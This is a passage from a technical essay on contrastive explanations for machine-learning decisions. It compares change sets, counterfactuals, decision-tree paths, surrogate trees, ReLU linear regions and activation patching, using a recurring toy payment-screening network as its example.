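Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the guaranteeing sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the change sets, and vice versa. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. If we fix some features but none from a particular change set, the features in that set can still change the label, so the label isn't guaranteed. If we fix at least one feature from every change set, the remaining free features don't include a complete change set, so they can't change the label. For A, a set that hits both {a} and {b} has to contain both features.

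The theorem can also be used to catch mistakes. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. It predicts that the user will skip long texts and read short ones that start a new thread or have a known author. For a short text by a known author in a new thread, they give the length and the thread as the only guaranteeing set. But the length and the author also guarantee that the user reads it. If the length and the thread were the only guaranteeing set, the theorem would imply that the thread alone is a change set, yet the user still reads a short follow-up by a known author. The actual change sets are the length alone, and the author and thread together.

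These sets retain some of the information that Shapley values lose through averaging. When both features are 1, the AND and OR models have identical Shapley values, but the change sets are {a} and {b} under AND, while the only change set under OR is {a, b}. The sets also distinguish the three payment-screening rules that gave payment A the same list of Shapley values.

| Rule | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
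| Flag when a and b differ (the bank's screen) | Change sets {a}, {b}; guaranteeing set {a, b} | Change sets {a}, {b}; guaranteeing set {a, b} |
| Flag only unannounced foreign payments | Change sets {a}, {b}; guaranteeing set {a, b} | Change set {b}; guaranteeing set {b} |
| Flag every foreign payment | Change set {a}; guaranteeing set {a} | Change set {a}; guaranteeing set {a} |

The sets for A show that an announcement would have helped under the bank's rule but not if the bank flagged every foreign payment. They don't distinguish the bank's rule from the simpler one that flags only unannounced foreign payments. B's sets do, because the simpler rule clears every announced payment. The sets for A and B together cover all four kinds of payment possible with two yes/no features, so they determine the whole rule, but with thirty features they would cover only a tiny part of it.

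A change set lists features but not their new values, so for the refused loan it would contain "income" but not £45,000. Changing those features may also produce a label other than the foil the person had in mind. A guaranteeing set can be very long when a model has many features, because it must guarantee the outcome for every combination of the other features' values, however unlikely.

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, relax the guarantee to a probability. A condition's sufficiency is the probability of the outcome given the condition, and its necessity is the probability of the condition given the outcome. If the four kinds of payment are equally common, foreign origin has a sufficiency of ½ for a flag. Foreign origin without an announcement has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of ½, because the other half of the flagged payments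 come from home after an announcement. Listing that combination as well raises the total necessity to 1, which makes the list a covering rule for flags. Watson and colleagues also show that, for a yes/no outcome, the quantity v(S) in the Shapley formula is a sufficiency of this kind. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which a feature raises the sufficiency of the others, and this averaging helps explain why it can hide the particular combinations that matter.

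### Two actual cases side by side

Change sets and guaranteeing sets each concern a single input, but answering the customer's second question requires comparing two. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues formalise that comparison in *Why this and not that?* (2025). Their answer has three parts: a statement true of one case, a matching statement true of the other, and a shared context true of both. The first statement plus the context must guarantee the first case's outcome, and the matching statement plus the context must guarantee the other's. They choose the shortest such answer and, if several are equally short, the one with the largest shared context.

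They explain the role of the context by comparing a cat and a dog. "Cannot fly" is not a difference between the two, since it is true of both, but it may belong in the context, where it separates cats and dogs from crows.

For payments A and B, the method gives the following answer.

| Part of the answer | Content |
|---|---|
| Statement about A | No announcement |
| Statement about B | Announcement |
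| Shared context | From abroad |

This solves the difficulty that Mahmood and colleagues found in Lipton's difference condition. The explanation includes the foreign origin without listing it as a difference, so a reader learns that the announcement made the difference *for payments from abroad*. Of the methods discussed so far, this one comes closest to the standard for a full answer at the level of inputs.

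It does not supply the whole covering rule, though. The method returns the same three parts under the simpler rule that flags only unannounced foreign payments. Under that rule, an announcement alone would clear B, but B's explanation still includes the foreign origin because of the method's preference for shared context and because omitting it would not shorten the answer. Geibinger and colleagues also define a global version, which contrasts all the inputs that get one label with all those that get the other. On the payment screen, its answer would amount to the complete rule, but for a large model it could be too long to read.

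There are two ways to explain why a single input got one label rather than another, and they can disagree. One finds the smallest change to the input that would alter the label. The other finds the shortest pair of reasons, one for each label. Suppose a program labels a bird a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. It labels a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. A large, white, web-footed bird with a pouch and no grey wing is therefore a pelican. The smallest change that would make it a seagull is to remove the pouch and shrink the bird. The shortest pair of reasons is that the pelican has a pouch, while a seagull would have no pouch, a small body and a grey wing. This second answer changes one more feature, but "grey wing" is a shorter reason than "white body and webbed feet".

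Geibinger and colleagues tried three of their methods, though not the comparison of two actual inputs, on decision trees only three or four levels deep, for classifying irises, wines and pieces of glass. One iris counted as a versicolor because its petals were between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long and at most 1.65 cm wide. With wider petals it would have been a virginica. (Their commentary names longer petals instead, but by their own formulas this flower would then still have been a versicolor.)

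### What exact answers cost

Small trees are a natural choice for such tests because the computation is hard. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, show that many of these problems have the same form. One looks for the smallest set of features S for which

v(S) ≥ δ,

where v(S) is the probability that fixing the features in S preserves the label or, for change sets, that varying them alters it. With δ = 1, the first of these is a strict guarantee. If distance means the number of changed features, the smallest change set is also the nearest counterfactual. Bassan and colleagues summarise earlier results on the cost of finding the smallest strict sets.

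| Model | Smallest change set | Smallest guaranteeing set |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Neural network | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |

Polynomial time means that running time grows manageably with the size of the problem. No known method always avoids an explosion in running time on NP-hard problems, and Σ₂ᵖ-hard problems are thought to be harder still. Guaranteeing sets take more computation to find because they are harder to check. One altered input is enough to confirm that a set of features can change the label, but confirming a guarantee requires ruling out every alteration. The comparison of two actual cases by Geibinger and colleagues is also in the harder class.

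Bassan and colleagues found that global explanations can be much easier to compute. A global explanation is a set of features that usually settles the label, averaged over all inputs. Given a fixed sample of data, they can find a minimal set in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network, while the same task for a single prediction remains NP-hard. This is because fixing more features never lowers the average probability of the label over all inputs but can lower the probability for a single input, as fixing the first feature does in Marques-Silva and Huang's four-feature tree. In a search for a single prediction, a feature's first effect therefore doesn't show whether it will be useful later. This advance concerns the features that settle the label for payments in general, whereas the customer asked about two particular payments.

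*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) warns against reading too much into hardness results, because they describe the worst case and programs that solve logical formulas routinely handle millions of variables. Marques-Silva reports that exact explanations of random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, were faster to compute than heuristic ones. He also acknowledges that the first experiments with exact explanations raised doubts about their practicality. The larger demonstrations on neural networks discussed here used approximate methods. Dhurandhar and colleagues ran their approximate search on the invoice network with 512 ReLU units and on a convolutional network for digits, and an approximate causal method has explained labels from ResNet50, a standard image classifier with fifty layers.

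### Causal models of depth two

That method is ReX, which Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2025) present in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. Like Miller's definitions, it uses a structural causal model. Each pixel is a variable, the label is another, and a single equation representing the entire network computes the label from the pixels. Chockler and colleagues describe the model as having depth two, because outside factors determine the pixels and the pixels determine the label.

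Since the causal model has no variables for the hidden units, no explanation drawn from it can include them. Chockler and colleagues leave them out on purpose, because they want a method for networks whose internals are inaccessible, such as proprietary ones in healthcare. The theory of causation does not require this omission. Networks 1 and 2 have the same causal model at depth two, but their models would differ if every unit had a variable.

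In ReX, an explanation is a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the original label when a masking colour covers the rest. A pixel is a cause of the label if one can mask a (possibly empty) group of other pixels without changing the label, but masking this pixel as well changes it. If the smallest such group has k pixels, the pixel's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). In the earlier examples, with 0 as the mask, each feature has responsibility 1 under AND and ½ under OR, because under OR one has to mask the other feature first. Payment A's missing announcement has no responsibility, because it is already 0 and masking it changes nothing.

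Exact answers again take too much computation, so ReX divides the picture into four random parts, tests combinations of them, and subdivides the parts that matter. It repeats this from many random starting divisions and averages the results. Then it adds pixels in order of responsibility until the network gives the original label. The number of network runs grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

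The explanations covered about 5% of the picture on average, and only 0.03% for one ladybird. This shows how little of a picture the network needs, but a picture that is 99.97% masking colour is very unlike a photograph, so the network's response to it may reveal little about how it handles the original. A picture can also have several explanations. ResNet50 could identify a bus with a person standing in front of it from the rear tyre alone, or from the front tyre and a sliver of the rear one. A picture of a starfish had four separate explanations, all of which explain why the network chose "starfish" but not why it chose "starfish" rather than "crab".

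Treating pixels as independent is reasonable for pictures, as Chockler and colleagues argue, because covering a cat's ear doesn't alter its eye. They accept that the assumption fails for tables of data, where changing one feature, such as a person's job, often changes another.

### Is a counterfactual already a full explanation?

Wachter and colleagues make the best case for saying yes. They want an explanation to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result. They argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic, which may involve millions of connected variables and would be very hard to convey to a layperson. An applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have got her the loan can check whether the lender recorded her income correctly and decide whether to apply again. The lender keeps its trade secrets.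 Wachter and colleagues still consider research into how models work internally important, but they claim that people affected by a decision needn't wait for it.

This is persuasive when the person has one decision to deal with and the explanation names something she can change. It explains less well why the outcomes differed, partly because there is seldom just one nearest change. Payment A has two, and one of the refused loans that Fernández-Loría and colleagues examined had fifteen minimal sets of changes. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several varied counterfactuals, selected for relevance and for whether the person can change the features involved. This is sensible, but the model does not determine which counterfactuals are relevant. If the question is why A and B had different outcomes, "you could have stayed at home" is correct but does not help answer it, because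 B's customer was abroad too.

Some nearby changes are also adversarial, meaning that they alter the label even though they seem irrelevant or are too small for a person to notice. They meet the basic definition of a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues want to exclude them on the grounds that they lie outside the space of real images, but Buijsman points out that real examples exist, such as brightly coloured glasses that fool face recognition. Excluding adversarial changes can also make the model look more sensible than it is, because it hides important facts about the model, such as that a tiny speckle would reverse a label.

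Buijsman's main objection is that a counterfactual contains no rule. The loan example, like the baseball and the window, satisfies us only because we supply a rule ourselves, in this case that lenders want higher incomes. A non-linear model may not follow the rule we supply. On the payment screen, this can harm the customer. If she is told that an announcement would have cleared payment A, she may start announcing travel whenever she might go away. If she then stays at home, the screen will flag her payments there. The counterfactual was true, but acting on the rule it suggested made things worse, which counts against it even by Wachter and colleagues' own standard of helping people get a better result next time. A guaranteeing set for B would have prevented the mistake by showing that the announcement clears a payment only in combination with foreign travel. A surrogate tree or an extracted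 rule could also do this, if it were accurate.

A counterfactual also leaves out the internal steps, and networks 1 and 2 have the same counterfactuals for every payment. But it gives an engineer who is asking about a single payment a second input to run, so they can compare the network's hidden values across the two runs. The choice between equally near counterfactuals can then affect the internal explanation as well. In network 1, announcing the trip clears payment A by switching on the cancelling unit, while staying at home clears it by switching off the counting unit. In network 2, either change switches off the same detector.

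## Models whose two paths can be read off exactly

For some non-linear models, anyone can write down every step from input to label. The simplest is the decision tree, which classifies an input by applying a series of tests to its features. Each result determines the next test until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a label. The input's path is the sequence of tests and their results.

Two inputs with different labels end at different leaves, so their paths must separate somewhere. They can be compared in four steps:

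1. Write out both paths from the root to the leaf.
2. Strike out the opening questions that both inputs answered in the same way.
3. Find the question where their answers differ.
4. List the later questions on each path and keep those that matter to the label.

A programmer could build the payment screen as a tree that tests the payment's origin first or as one that tests the announcement first. Both trees label all four kinds of payment correctly.

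| | Origin first | Announcement first |
|---|---|---|
| Path of A | Abroad → no announcement → flag | No announcement → abroad → flag |
| Path of B | Abroad → announcement → clear | Announcement → abroad → clear |
| Shared start | Abroad | None |
| Where the paths separate | Second question | First question |
| Later questions | None | Origin, on both paths |

In the first tree, both payments came from abroad, and then the lack of an announcement led to a flag for A while an announcement led to clearance for B. In the second tree, the paths split at once, and each then tests origin. Both payments came from abroad, but this leads to a flag on one path and clearance on the other. Step 2 therefore removes only the shared start. Removing every shared answer would also remove the foreign origin, without which the announcement would have had the opposite effect.

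The same function therefore has two different pairs of paths, just as it has two different networks. The customer could follow either pair of paths without help, which is not true of the networks.

### Questions that make no difference

Step 4 is harder than it looks, because a path can include tests that did not affect the label. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives the example of a tree that outputs 1 when x₁ or x₂ is 1. The tree tests x₁ first. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the path includes both tests, although x₂ = 1 is enough to make the output 1.

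The surplus can grow without limit. A tree for "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)" checks all four features when the input is 1, 0, 1, 1, but the last two values alone guarantee the output. Adding more pairs of features makes the longest path longer, while two values are still enough to guarantee the output. Pruning doesn't help, because removing any question from this tree would make some of its answers wrong. Izza and colleagues also examined trees that standard programs had learned from public datasets. In some of them, paths with redundant questions covered as much as 98% of all possible inputs. A later paper, *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022), reports the same problem in trees from a program designed to produce the sparsest accurate tree. One path in these trees had five questions when two were enough.

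Redundant questions can seriously distort a comparison. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) uses a loan tree with seven paths as an illustration.

| Age | Other answers on the path | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 | Clerk, income up to 900 | Refuse |
| Up to 25 | Clerk, income over 900 | Grant |
| Up to 17 | Other job | Refuse |
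| Over 17, up to 25 | Other job | Grant |
| Over 25 | Income up to 1,500, clerk | Refuse |
| Over 25 | Income up to 1,500, other job | Grant |
| Over 25 | Income over 1,500 | Grant |

Suppose two people with an income of 800 apply for a loan. A 22-year-old clerk is refused, and a 30-year-old with a different job is accepted. The job alone made the difference, because a 30-year-old clerk with this income would also be refused, and a 22-year-old with the other job would be accepted. Age appears to explain the difference because the two applicants' paths through the tree separate at the first question, which is about age, but the answer only determined which questions came next.

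Izza and colleagues give a quick test for redundancy. A question is redundant if the other answers on the path still rule out every path to a different label. The clerk's job or income rules out each of the four paths to a loan, so the age question is redundant. For the successful applicant, the income question is redundant but the age question is not, because the tree rejects anyone 17 or under with that job. The clerk isn't under 17 either, so even the two shortened paths don't isolate the difference. Finding it also requires swapping the applicants' ages and jobs and running the tree again.

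Marques-Silva concludes from such results that people are wrong to regard trees as interpretable models that need no further explanation. This is a fair warning against presenting a path as the reason for a decision, but a redundant question is still a step that the tree carried out, so a record of what happened should include the question about the clerk's age. That question should be left out of an explanation of why she was refused and the other applicant was not, because a path difference consists only of steps that differ *and* produce the two outcomes.

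Change sets, the minimal sets of features that could alter a label, are easier to find in a tree. Izza and colleagues show that each one corresponds to a path with a different label, so an input can't have more change sets than the tree has such paths. Listing the features of the input that conflict with each of these paths, then discarding any set that contains a smaller one, leaves the change sets. For the clerk, the four paths to a loan conflict on income, on job, on age and job, and on age and income. Only the first two sets remain, so either a higher income or another job could have got her the loan.

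### Hundreds of pairs of paths

Single trees are often less accurate than a random forest, which trains many trees on varied samples of the data and combines their votes. Each input follows an exact path through every tree, so comparing two inputs in a forest of 500 trees produces 500 pairs of paths and two vote counts.

A forest of three trees is still readable. *Contrastive Reasons*, in the documentation for PyXAI, a library that computes logical explanations, contains one with four yes/no features. The table compares an input in which all four features are 1 with one in which x₄ is 0.

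| Tree | Questions for 1, 1, 1, 1 | Questions for 1, 1, 1, 0 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | x₄, x₂, x₃, x₁ | x₄ | Yes, no |
| Second | x₂ | x₂ | Yes, yes |
| Third | x₃, x₂, x₄ | x₃, x₂, x₄ | Yes, no |

Both inputs follow the same path through the second tree, so that tree does not help explain the difference. In the other two trees, the paths separate at the question about x₄, which comes first in one tree and last in the other. The vote falls from three out of three to one out of three, so the label changes.

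The trees in a large forest seldom agree so neatly. Suppose that 270 of 500 trees vote to flag one payment and 240 vote to flag another, with more than 250 votes needed for a flag. Perhaps 50 trees flag only the first payment, 20 flag only the second, and 430 treat both alike. The 20 trees reduce the difference that needs explaining. No single tree among the 50 was decisive, because the first payment would still have had 269 votes without it. Lipton's unsolved problem of reinforcing and opposing differences therefore arises in almost every comparison within a large forest.

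The logical explanations that summarise a forest can also become very long. In a second example, PyXAI trains 100 trees to distinguish handwritten fours from nines, with 98.5% accuracy. It then searched for the smallest change that would alter the label of a picture of a 4. When it reached its ten-second time limit, it returned 57 conditions on individual pixels, such as pixel 153 being at most 1.5. Some of these conditions may be unnecessary because the search was cut short. But even a shorter list would describe pixels rather than pen strokes, and would not show how the trees reached their votes.

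### Trees fitted to other models

Because small trees are easy to read, several methods fit one to a more complicated model near a single input and read the explanation from the tree. The tree is a surrogate model, like LIME's weighted sum, but it can represent dependence between features.

van der Waa and colleagues use this approach to answer why a model chose one class rather than another. Their method collects or generates inputs, labels them with the original model, and gives more weight to those that resemble the input in question. It then trains a foil tree, which only has to separate the foil from all other classes. The input ends up at one leaf, and the method looks for the nearest leaf labelled as the foil, counting the questions between them. Finally, it removes the questions that both leaves share and merges those that concern the same feature. Because the tree is trained on the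 foil, "why A rather than B?" and "why B rather than A?" use different trees and can have different answers.

The evaluation of foil trees covered four kinds of model and three small datasets with 4 to 13 features. The explanations contained 1.33 conditions on average, and the trees' mean agreement with the original models was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the diabetes data, explanations for three of the four models averaged fewer than one condition because the method sometimes found no difference between fact and foil.

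One of their examples shows how easily a short explanation can look convincing even when it is wrong. In an imagined dialogue, the system has identified an iris as a setosa and explains that a versicolor would have a petal width of at most 0.8 cm. This must be the wrong way round, since setosas have the narrower petals. The software's own documentation, Robeer (2018), *Contrastive and counterfactual explanations for machine learning (ML)*, gives the opposite direction, with a random forest choosing setosa rather than versicolor because the sepal was at most 6.517 cm long and the petal at most 0.868 cm wide. Robeer adds that raising both measurements above these limits would have changed the forest's answer. The tree only supports a prediction that it would, so one would have to run the forest on the altered flower to be sure.

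LORE, Guidotti and colleagues' method, uses a more elaborate procedure to choose the inputs for training the tree. It starts with copies of the original input and alters them over ten generations, exchanging some values between copies and replacing others at random. It keeps copies that stay close to the original, half with the original label and half with the other label. This concentrates the training inputs around the decision boundary. The explanation consists of the input's path through the tree, stated as a rule, and the paths to the other label whose conditions the input comes closest to meeting.

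In the loan tree, the clerk's rule refuses clerks aged up to 25 with an income up to 900. LORE would add two counterfactual rules, one for an income over 900 and one for another job, because she fails only one condition in each. It would leave out the two paths for applicants over 25 because she fails two conditions in each.

On three datasets, LORE's trees agreed almost perfectly with the original models on the generated inputs, scoring 0.993. But the trees had been trained on those same inputs, so the score overstates how well they match the models. A stricter test is to change the input just enough to satisfy a counterfactual rule and run the original model on it. The model agreed with the tree only 58.8% of the time. Since there were only two labels, about four in ten of the proposed changes failed to alter the outcome. The two results are compatible because the changed inputs lie just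 across the tree's boundary, where even a small error in its position gives the wrong label. The position of the boundary is also what matters most for a contrastive explanation. Guidotti and colleagues tried four simpler ways of choosing training inputs, which did worse on the stricter test, at 35% to 50%.

Buijsman objects to the form of LORE's output. In his example, the rule for refusal applies to an income of exactly 800 and a counterfactual rule for approval applies to incomes above 900, so neither covers incomes in between. The rules therefore don't provide the single generalisation that Woodward's account requires, one that covers both the actual case and the alternative. The two rules from the loan tree meet at 900, so such a gap is avoidable. Buijsman himself notes that a tree almost automatically covers counterfactual cases, because each question has more than one branch, so showing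 the user the relevant part of the tree instead of separate rules would largely meet his objection.

A third method, *CEnt* (El Zini, Mansour and Awad, 2023), is designed for people who want a different outcome. It trains a tree on 1,000 neighbours of the input, half from each class, and searches for the easiest route from the input's leaf to a leaf with the desired label. Users can set how hard each change is, for example by rating a change of job as twice as hard as a move. The method blocks impossible steps, such as losing a degree. CEnt then tests its suggestions on the original model, trying up to 50 if necessary. This testing probably helps explain why about 90% of its final suggestions changed the outcome, although its trees agreed with the models only 87% to 99% of the time.

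CEnt's route is a list of changes to an applicant, not a model's internal steps. The method also removes features that nobody can change, such as race or sex, before it trains the tree. This makes its advice practical, but the tree can't show that the original model relied on one of those features. If two applicants received different outcomes because of their sex, the tree could only attribute the difference to something else.

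Even a perfectly accurate surrogate tree has its own path, which may have nothing to do with the original model's. On the payment screen, a tree trained on all four payments could get every label right, whether the bank ran network 1 or network 2. The tree could test either feature first. Neither test reduces the uncertainty about the label by itself, since half of the payments abroad are suspicious and so are half of those at home. A program that chooses tests one at a time would have to break the tie by some arbitrary rule. If the resulting tree tested origin first, that order would reflect the rule rather than anything in the bank's network. Surrogate trees can supply the input difference and, near the input, a covering rule, but they can't supply the path difference.

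### One linear formula at a time

A network built from ReLU units does not require a surrogate, because it divides into exact linear formulas. A ReLU unit is on if its input is above zero and off otherwise. The activation pattern of an input to the network is the list of units it turns on.

Once the pattern is fixed, nothing non-linear remains. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, some of which are zero, and these sums multiply out to a single weighted sum of the features. For a network with L hidden layers,

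score = v · D_L W_L … D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ x + constant,

where x is the input, W₁ to W_L hold the weights of the layers, v holds the weights that produce the score, and each D keeps the values of the units that are on and replaces the others with zero. All inputs with the same pattern share one formula, and they form a region of the input space with flat sides. The whole network is a patchwork of such linear regions.

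The table gives the formulas for the two payment networks, counting a unit whose input is exactly 0 as off.

| Payment | Units on in network 1 | Formula | Units on in network 2 | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | Counting | a + b | First detector | a − b |
| Case B | Counting, cancelling | 2 − a − b | None | 0 |
| Home, no announcement | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| Home, announcement | Counting | a + b | Second detector | b − a |

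The procedure for trees works here too. Çağlar Aytekin pointed out in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022) that one can rewrite such a network as a tree in which each question is whether a unit is on and each leaf holds a formula. For network 1, the first question is whether a + b exceeds 0, and the second is whether it exceeds 1. The answer to the first is yes for both A and B. They separate at the second, where the cancelling unit is off for A and on for B. In network 2, they separate at the first detector.

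A formula holds only inside its region. If the customer in case A announces the payment, the announcement switches on the cancelling unit and moves her into B's region, where the score is 0. If she still used a + b, she would get a score of 2 and wrongly expect a stronger flag.

The convention about exact zeros also affects the explanation. In case A, the input to the cancelling unit is exactly 0, so A lies on the border between two regions, where both formulas give a score of 1. If we counted that unit as on, A and B would both follow 2 − a − b, and we would say that the announcement has a weight of −1, without mentioning a switch. Both descriptions give the right scores. Such ties are rare for a finely measured quantity but common with yes/no features and whole-number weights.

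Lingyang Chu, Xia Hu and colleagues introduced OpenBox, a method for computing these formulas, in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018). For a given input, OpenBox returns the formula and the boundaries of the region where it applies. The formula is exact, unlike a surrogate's. The method is also consistent, because two inputs in the same region always get the same formula, whereas LIME can give different weights each time it draws random copies.

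The weights in the formula are the gradient at that input. OpenBox adds a guarantee of how far they apply. If two inputs lie in the same region, multiplying each weight by the difference in its feature fully accounts for the difference in score, as it does for a linear classifier. No single list of weights can do this for inputs in different regions.

In 2020, Zicun Cong, Chu and colleagues extended the approach to models that outsiders can only query. A formula with n weights and a constant has n + 1 unknowns, so someone can solve for them by running the model on n + 1 suitably chosen nearby inputs. An extra query checks that the inputs all lie in the same region. Because the formula can be recovered from inputs and outputs alone, it belongs to the function rather than to the steps that compute it. For example, the variant 2·ReLU(a − b) − (a − b) gives the same scores as network 2 and also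 has the formula a − b in case A. But the variant doubles a value and subtracts it once, while network 2 uses only its first detector. Describing the path therefore requires the activation pattern and the weights between the units as well as the formula.

### How many regions and how many routes?

The number of regions determines whether anyone could read the whole patchwork. A network with 300 ReLU units has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns, but most never occur. In network 1, for example, the cancelling unit can't be on while the counting unit is off.

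In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Boris Hanin and David Rolnick proved that for networks with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of units. Their experiments suggested that the number also stays far below the theoretical maximum after training. In a network with 300 units, one would expect a straight line between two cases to cross something like hundreds of regions, few enough to record which unit switches at each border. Integrated gradients, with the second case as the baseline, adds up the effects along the same line. Keeping the effects in each region separate would show where a feature's effect changes direction, although many of the points between two real applicants describe people who could not exist.

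Listing the formula for every region remains impractical. A second paper by Hanin and Rolnick, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), puts the typical number of regions for N units and n features at roughly Nⁿ/n!, ignoring constants. For 300 units and ten features, this is about 1.6 × 10¹⁸. That is far smaller than 2³⁰⁰ but still more than the number of payments a bank will ever process, so nearly every customer could have a separate formula. In a toolkit for ReLU networks, Agus Sudjianto and colleagues (2020) therefore merge regions to obtain a simpler model, which is easier to read but no longer reproduces the original network exactly.

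A formula also does not show how its weights came about. Each weight in the formula is a sum over routes. A route runs from one feature through one unit in every layer to the score. If every unit on the route is on, it contributes the feature's value times the network's weights along it. Otherwise it contributes zero. Network 1 has four routes from its features, plus one that starts from the constant −1 inside the cancelling unit.

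| Route to the score in network 1 | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign origin, through the counting unit | 1 | 1 |
| Announcement, through the counting unit | 0 | 1 |
| Foreign origin, through the cancelling unit | 0 | −2 |
| Announcement, through the cancelling unit | 0 | −2 |
| Constant, through the cancelling unit | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 0 |

The third row shows that foreign origin contributes differently to the two scores, even though both payments came from abroad. Comparing the inputs cannot explain this difference, which arises because the announcement opened a second route by which foreign origin affects the score. A condition that both payments share can therefore be part of the path difference. The second route is also why the announcement clears only payments from abroad.

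A network with ten features and three hidden layers of 100 units is small by current standards, but it has 10 × 100 × 100 × 100 routes to a single output, or 10 million. If half the units in each layer are on for a given input, 1.25 million routes are open. A complete comparison of two customers would list that many routes for each, and many large contributions might cancel out.

Exact formulas of this kind exist only for networks made of linear pieces, such as image classifiers that combine ReLU units with operations like taking the maximum of several values. Many language models use smooth functions in place of ReLU, and their attention mechanism multiplies computed values together. Fixing which units are active does not make such a model linear. A computer can still record every intermediate value, but those values do not reduce to a single weighted sum of the inputs.

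Whether people can understand an exact path depends less on the type of model than on how many steps differ between the two cases and whether those steps mean anything to the reader. A shallow tree is easy to understand because it has few steps, and they test familiar features such as age and income. A forest of 500 trees also tests familiar features, but in far too many steps to follow. A large ReLU network has too many steps as well, and most of its units have no obvious meaning.

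The full list of routes is still useful as a check on shorter explanations. If an engineer suggests that a dozen routes account for the difference between two payments, she can add up their contributions and see how much of the difference in score remains. But she cannot tell from this sum what the network would have done without those routes, because changing one value can switch later units on or off, which opens some routes and closes others. To find out, she would have to change the value and run the network again.

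## Swapping internal values between two runs

Activation patching tests what a network would have done if one of its internal values had been replaced with the value from another actual run. To explain why the screen flagged payment A and cleared payment B, an engineer runs the network on both payments and stores every hidden value. She then runs the network on A again, overwrites one hidden value with the corresponding value from B, and lets the network recalculate the later steps. If the outcome changes, that value carries at least part of the difference between the two cases. She repeats this for each value she wants to test.

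Most research on patching concerns language models, where choosing between two next words resembles choosing between two labels. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers can run the model on the Colosseum text but replace one internal value with the corresponding value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", the component that produced this value probably helps select the city.

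Of the methods so far, patching is closest in form to the contrastive question about two cases. Copying a value that is the same in both runs changes nothing, so patching leaves out the steps that the cases share, as Lipton's difference condition requires. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these texts finds the components that deal with Merkel and Biden, but not the ones that recognise a question about a political leader or make the answer a country, because those work the same way in both runs.

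### Patching the payment screen

In network 1, the hidden values are 1 and 0 for payment A and 2 and 1 for payment B, and the score is the first value minus twice the second. In network 2, the hidden values are 1 and 0 for A and 0 and 0 for B, and the score is the sum of the two values. The table shows what happens to A's score when the engineer copies values from B.

| Copied from B into A | Network 1 | Network 2 |
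|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − 0 = 1 (flag) | 1 + 0 = 1 (flag) |
| First hidden value | 2 − 0 = 2 (flag) | 0 + 0 = 0 (clear) |
| Second hidden value | 1 − 2 = −1 (clear) | 1 + 0 = 1 (flag) |
| Both | 2 − 2 = 0 (clear) | 0 + 0 = 0 (clear) |

Only the cancelling unit can clear the payment by itself in network 1, and only the first detector can in network 2. The two scores differ by 1 in both networks, and the same results also break down that difference.

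| Contribution to A's score minus B's | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | −1 | 1 |
| Second unit | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

This is the path difference, which methods that look only at inputs and outputs cannot find. The ledger also deals with opposing differences, a problem Lipton left unsolved, by giving the size and direction of each. The entries add up exactly to the total because the score is a weighted sum of the hidden values. In a deeper network, the effect of one value can depend on another, so the effects of separate patches may not add up to the total.

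A standing objection to patching is that it puts the network into states that never occur. On real payments, network 1 scores 0 or 1, but the patched runs score 2 and −1. The hidden values behind these scores can't occur together either, since the cancelling unit can't be at 1 when the counting unit has counted only one yes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports that several studies defend patching because each component receives only values it would really take, unlike methods that add noise or set a component to a constant. That is true of each value separately, but not of the combination.

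The impossible combination does little harm in network 1, because the last step applies the same weights to whatever it receives. In a deep network, later units might respond to it in ways that training didn't shape. Copying both values at once would avoid the problem by reproducing B's actual state, but it wouldn't show which unit mattered. The engineer may also care about some of the artificial states for their own sake. For instance, copying A's value for the cancelling unit into B has the same effect as a fault that holds the unit at zero.

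### Needed for one outcome, or enough for the other?

The engineer can also copy values from A into B. In network 1, copying A's value for the cancelling unit raises B's score to 2 and gets B flagged, while copying A's value for the counting unit lowers B's score to −1. Both directions therefore point to the cancelling unit. Copying from B into A tests whether A's own value was necessary for the flag, and copying from A into B tests whether A's value is sufficient to flag B.

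Researchers usually call one run clean and the other corrupted. Copying a corrupted value into the clean run is *noising*, and copying a clean value into the corrupted run is *denoising*. Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR gates to show that the two can give different results. Suppose a unit has two inputs, u and v, both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run.

| Patch | If the unit computes u AND v | If the unit computes u OR v |
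|---|---|---|
| Noising: copy the 0 for u into the clean run | Output changes to 0 | Output stays at 1 |
| Denoising: copy the 1 for u into the corrupted run | Output stays at 0 | Output changes to 1 |

The same holds for v, so an engineer who patches one value at a time in only one direction will miss both inputs to one of the gates. Patching in both directions finds them and shows which gate it is. Shapley values lose this information by averaging.

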